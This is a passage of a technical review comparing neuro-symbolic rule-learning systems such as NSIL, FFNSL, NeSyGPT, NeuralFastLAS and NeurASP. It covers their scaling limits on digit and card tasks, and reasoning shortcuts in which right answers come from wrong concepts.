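The tests on 100-digit sequences show that the rules generalise to inputs 20 times longer than any in training. They don't test distributional shift, because the digits in the longer sequences came from the same collection as the training images. Neither the NSIL paper nor its appendix includes an experiment on shifted images. FFNSL's results with unfamiliar card decks don't apply to NSIL either, because they depended on a network that stayed fixed while FFNSL learned the rules.

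The paper's ethics statement says users should monitor NSIL for distributional shift and may need to retrain it. Retraining could be easier than with FFNSL, because NSIL would need only new target labels, such as sums, and no labels for the individual images. The team did not test this.

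## Where the two systems break: many possible concepts and wrong concepts

Two handwritten digits can form 100 sequences. Four cards from one deck can form about 6.5 million, and ten cards about 5.74 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The increase hardly affects FFNSL, because its network classifies each card separately and passes on only one reading of each trick, so 104 tricks give the symbolic learner 104 examples. NSIL has no labelled cards, so it has to consider every sequence that could explain a target label.

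Even with the correct rules of the card game, NSIL's ASP solver would have to list every sequence of four cards that fits a label before the network could learn from a single trick. The label "player 2" fits 658,008 sequences, and "player 1" fits about 4.5 million of the 6.5 million possible. Because "player 1" fits so many sequences, it also gives the network very little information about any one card.

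The number of corrective examples also grows, from 1,900 pairs in the addition task to about 26 million in the card game. Cunnington and colleagues round the examples' weights to whole numbers. When a label's error rate is split among more than 200 sequences, even a rate of 100% gives weights that round to zero, so mistakes alone no longer cause the learner to change its rules.

### More relations, longer searches

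NSIL also slows down when it has more relations to build rules from. In the NSIL paper, Cunnington and colleagues measured how long NSIL took to find the correct rules for Even9Plus with five lists of relations. All five included "=", "even" and "not even".

| Other relations in the search space | Iterations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| "plus one" to "plus nine" | 1 | 402 |
| +, "plus nine" | 2 | 475 |
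| +, −, ×, ÷, "plus nine" | 2 | 548 |
| +, "plus one" to "plus nine" | 2 | 881 |
| +, −, ×, ÷, "plus one" to "plus nine" | 2 | 57,869 |

The main configuration took eight minutes and the longest run took 16 hours. Both needed two iterations, so the extra time went into the work within each iteration. Adding three operators lengthened the run by about a minute and adding eight "plus" relations lengthened it by about seven, so neither result suggested that adding both would take 16 hours. In the fastest run, "+" was not in the list, so NSIL could not start from its usual wrong guess, addition, and it was right on the first iteration.

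A large search space can slow FFNSL's symbolic learner as well, but FFNSL runs the search only once.

### A better card reader

*The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2024) returns to FFNSL's design but replaces the network. Its system, NeSyGPT, uses BLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on large collections of images and text. The team fine-tuned BLIP to answer questions such as "which rank is this?" and "which suit is this?". BLIP answers in free text, so NeSyGPT picks the permitted answer with the closest spelling and passes it to ILASP or FastLAS.

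BLIP correctly identified 98.3% of cards from a standard deck when given one labelled image of each of the 52 cards. ILASP needed 10 labelled tricks to learn the correct rules, whether there were four players or ten. The original FFNSL experiments used 27,300 labelled images and 104 tricks. BLIP correctly identified 99.9% of cards from the Adversarial Captain America deck, but it had trained on that deck, so this result did not test distributional shift.

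The study also compared the older systems on the card task. FFNSL, using its own newer pretrained network, was the next-best rule learner, though it needed more labelled images to read cards equally well. NSIL reached the 24-hour time limit, as did NeurASP, which already had the correct rules. The team had capped its solver at 5,000 sequences per trick, less than 1% of those that fit "player 2".

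Pretraining helped less on some tasks. On a hitting set task made from photographs of plant leaves, FFNSL and NeSyGPT performed similarly. On CLEVR-Hans, whose images contain up to ten objects each, BLIP was fine-tuned on 9,000 images but described only 41% of images without any error, and the learned rules were about 83% accurate. Fine-tuning first on 70,000 images from a related collection raised these figures to 93% and 100%.

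NeSyGPT dropped FFNSL's confidence-based penalties. It gave every example a penalty of 10, except in CLEVR-Hans, which had more examples and used a penalty of 1. The change makes sense when the readings are nearly perfect, because there are few errors to discount. It also means the study adds no support for basing penalties on the network's confidence.

In one baseline, GPT-4 wrote the rules instead of a symbolic learner. It succeeded on addition and the four-player card game but failed on Even9Plus and the ten-player game. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these failures are weak evidence of what language models can do in late 2026. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein and Naik (2025) argue that prompting a large pretrained model and giving it symbolic programs is a better route than training a neuro-symbolic system from scratch, as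 NSIL does. Theirs is a position paper, and it does not establish how well current models would do on the card game.

### Learning the rules once

*NeuralFastLAS* (Charalambous, Aspis and Russo, 2023), also from Imperial College London, keeps NSIL's goal of learning without concept labels but tries to make the learning faster by removing the repeated rule search. It first computes a reduced set of rules, as FastLAS does. It then trains the network on all of these rules at once, while learning a probability for each rule. It chooses the final rules only at the end, balancing their length against how well they fit the network's predictions.

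The table compares it with NSIL on formulas over three digits and on Even9Plus, averaged over ten runs with a small search space.

| Task | NSIL accuracy | NeuralFastLAS accuracy | NSIL minutes | NeuralFastLAS minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + c | 8.0% | 96.3% | 18.2 | 0.8 |
| a × b + c | 86.4% | 96.5% | 46.8 | 1.7 |
| a × b × c | 96.2% | 96.8% | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Even9Plus | 79.9% | 97.7% | 13.7 | 0.3 |

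NSIL succeeded with two digits, where its first guess at the formula happened to be right, but it failed on a + b + c. Several wrong formulas, such as a × a + b, can also produce every total from 0 to 27. The network adapted to a wrong formula and read 12% of digits correctly, about the same as chance.

The Even9Plus result is more surprising, because NSIL scored 98% on that task in its own paper. Charalambous and colleagues report that NSIL usually did about as well as NeuralFastLAS but sometimes got stuck after a wrong first guess, and that its accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points. They also found that NSIL timed out when the search space contained "plus one" to "plus nine", whereas the NSIL paper reports success with the same list in under seven minutes. They cite the 2022 version of NSIL, so later improvements may explain the different results. The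 NSIL team also discarded corrective examples with low weights in some of its timing runs.

This speed comes with the limits of the first FastLAS release. NeuralFastLAS cannot learn sums of arbitrary length, which need recursion; hitting sets, which need choice rules; or the card rules, which need the concept of a "beaten" player that the examples don't mention. It also lists every possible reading of each example, so it can handle more rules but not millions of card sequences.

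NeuralFastLAS is guaranteed to find the correct rules only if the network's confidence in the true reading exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of examples and the length of the rules. For 100 examples and rules of length 3, the network's probability of error could be no more than about e<sup>−300</sup>. In the experiments, NeuralFastLAS found the right rules with confidence far below this threshold, so the threshold is sufficient but not necessary.

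### A faster NeurASP

Rader and Russo (2026), in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*, sped up NeurASP, the program that trains NSIL's network. The original version called the ASP solver once for each training example. But the sequences that fit a label depend only on the label, and two-digit addition has 19 labels. Rader and Russo stored the solver's answer for each label, which reduced the number of calls from 30,000 to 19. They also replaced nested loops with operations that process all the sequences together.

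| Task | Original NeurASP | Improved NeurASP |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 10 minutes | 27 seconds |
| Sum of two cards | 46 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Sum of three cards | almost 4 days (extrapolated) | 2 hours |
| Sum of four cards | over 100 days (extrapolated) | 18 hours |

With four cards, the trained system still got only 60% of the sums and 86% of the individual cards right, and results varied considerably between runs.

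All of these tests used fixed, hand-written rules, so we can only infer that NSIL would benefit. The inference is reasonable for digit tasks, because NSIL would only have to refresh the stored answers when its rules changed. The speed-up would not shorten the search for rules or reduce the number of corrective examples. It also would not be enough for the card game, where each of the four labels fits hundreds of thousands or millions of sequences. A label in the four-card sum fits about 40,000 on average. Rader and Russo say that NeurASP still cannot solve a task with millions of sequences per label.

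Clustering can avoid the need to list sequences. Embed2Sym trains a network on target labels, groups images that the network represents similarly, and then works out which concept each group stands for. *Embed2Rule scalable neuro-symbolic learning via latent space weak-labelling* (Aspis, Albinhassan and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach from given rules to learned ones. Matching groups to concepts is the difficult step. Embed2Sym timed out on Rader and Russo's card tasks because 52 groups can match 52 cards in 52! ways, or about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup>.

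### Right answers from wrong concepts

Even if NSIL were faster, its concepts would still have to mean what their names suggest, because the case for readable rules depends on this. In the NeSyGPT study, Cunnington and colleagues present neuro-symbolic AI as a way to deploy AI safely, since people can inspect the rules, adjust them by hand and obtain formal guarantees of how they behave. They add that BLIP is hard to interpret and that users should monitor it. The guarantees cover what the rules do with symbols, so they apply to the world only if the network assigns those symbols correctly.

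*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops every time. Then someone adds a rule that in an emergency the car may go if there is no pedestrian. In an emergency with a pedestrian ahead, the network detects a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a system reaches right answers through wrong concepts.

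NeurASP takes such shortcuts even when its rules are correct. In one of Rader and Russo's tasks, a card's value is its rank multiplied by a number for its suit, so the three of clubs and the two of spades are both worth 6. With two cards per example, NeurASP got 98% of the totals right but identified only 67% of the cards correctly.

When a system learns the rules as well as the concepts, both can be wrong in ways that cancel out. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). In their example, the task is to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd (1) or even (0), and the training data never show an even digit followed by an odd one. The network learns to read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and the learned rule is "subtract the second digit from the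 first".

| Images | Network's reading | Answer from the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 7 (not in training) | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

The rule is short and readable, but someone who assumes that "digit" refers to the actual digit will misunderstand what the system does. The rule would still score as highly interpretable if interpretability were measured by counting its atoms.

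Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model, a neural network that predicts concepts and then a label from them, on this data. Its F1 score was 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on even-odd pairs. Labelling every digit raised the even-odd score only to 0.40. Also giving the model examples of the right answer for given digits raised it to 0.97. They did not test FFNSL or NSIL, but the 0.40 score suggests that FFNSL could have a similar problem. Its labelled images guard against wrong concepts, but it can still learn wrong rules if the training examples leave out the cases that contradict them.

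### How well NSIL is protected

NSIL is partly protected against learning wrong concepts because people fix the list of concepts in advance and relations such as "even" and "+" have fixed meanings. The system therefore cannot rename the digits and then invent a rule to undo the renaming. The team also measured directly how well the network recognised digits. When trained on all the data, it read 98.9% of digits correctly on addition and 98.6% on Even9Plus.

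However, those tasks allow few shortcuts. Under the addition rule, two images of a 3 must total 6, so a network that reads both the same way must read each as 3. Bortolotti and colleagues list two-digit addition as a task that provably has no joint shortcuts. Even9Plus is similar once the rules are right, because nearly every label reveals the second digit and the same network reads both images.

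The hitting set task should be harder, because swapping all the 2s and 3s never changes whether a hitting set exists. NSIL still classified 99.3% of the handwritten digits correctly, possibly because the elements of each set always came in ascending order, which would rule out any swap if the solver took the order into account.

The NSIL team noticed one shortcut, in a variant of this task where the answer is always "no" if there are at least three sets and any of them contains element 1. For many of these inputs, the system can reach the right answer by misclassifying any image as a 1. With pictures of clothing, NSIL's accuracy was 95.4% on this variant and 87.5% on the standard task, although its network classified the images no more accurately on the variant (89.4%) than on the standard task (89.7%).

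The preference for short rules can favour either the right concept or a wrong one. In the odd-even example, subtraction takes one condition, while the correct rule has to add the digits and then test the result. If both were in the search space, a learner that minimises length would select subtraction once the network's readings fitted it. The corrective examples would then reinforce the mistake, because the error rate would be zero and the network's confidence would be high.

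In the 2024 NeSyGPT paper, Cunnington and colleagues acknowledged that end-to-end approaches are hard to control and can learn unintended concepts, and they called this a challenge to AI safety.

### When shortcuts can be ruled out

Bortolotti and colleagues proved the main theoretical result that covers learned rules. If no definite set of wrong readings and rules fits the training data, no uncertain mixture of them does either. Any model that fits the data perfectly then has the intended concepts and rules, up to renaming. The proof assumes that each image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that hedging between two readings never makes a label more probable. Few tasks are likely to rule out every wrong set by chance. For the odd-even task with digits 0 to 4, the team counted 64 shortcuts with the rules fixed and about 100,000 with the rules learned.

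More is known when the rules are fixed. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, wrote an ASP program that lists every concept assignment that satisfies the rules. Suppose there are images of the digits 0 to 3, and the only evidence is that the images of 0 and 3 total 3, as do the images of 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one assignments fit, but if a person identifies the 0 and the 1, only the correct assignment remains. Their repair method adds such facts until no shortcut is left. Checking that none is left is coNP-complete, so it may take impractically long on large tasks. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) also assumes fixed rules, and examines when symmetries in them account for the alternative assignments.

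NSIL's rules are fixed once training ends, so people could then apply this kind of check to them. Even a simple version would expose the odd-even shortcut. Given the true digits 7 and 4, the learned rule returns 3, but the label is 1. The check would need a few hand-labelled images, far fewer than FFNSL needs to train a card reader.

Preventing joint shortcuts during training is harder. Bortolotti and colleagues tried several standard remedies, and only contrastive learning clearly helped. This method trains a network to assign the same concepts to altered copies of an image. It stopped the network from merging different digits but did not make the concepts or rules more accurate. According to Marconato and colleagues, working out how much data makes joint shortcuts unlikely would require a statistical theory that does not yet exist.

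A pretrained reader like BLIP avoids part of the problem because it learns what "hearts" means from outside the task. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to help for this reason, but they cite recent studies in which vision-language models failed to identify basic visual concepts. They also describe work in which language models that wrote both the concepts and the program for a task invented poorly grounded symbols and still scored well.
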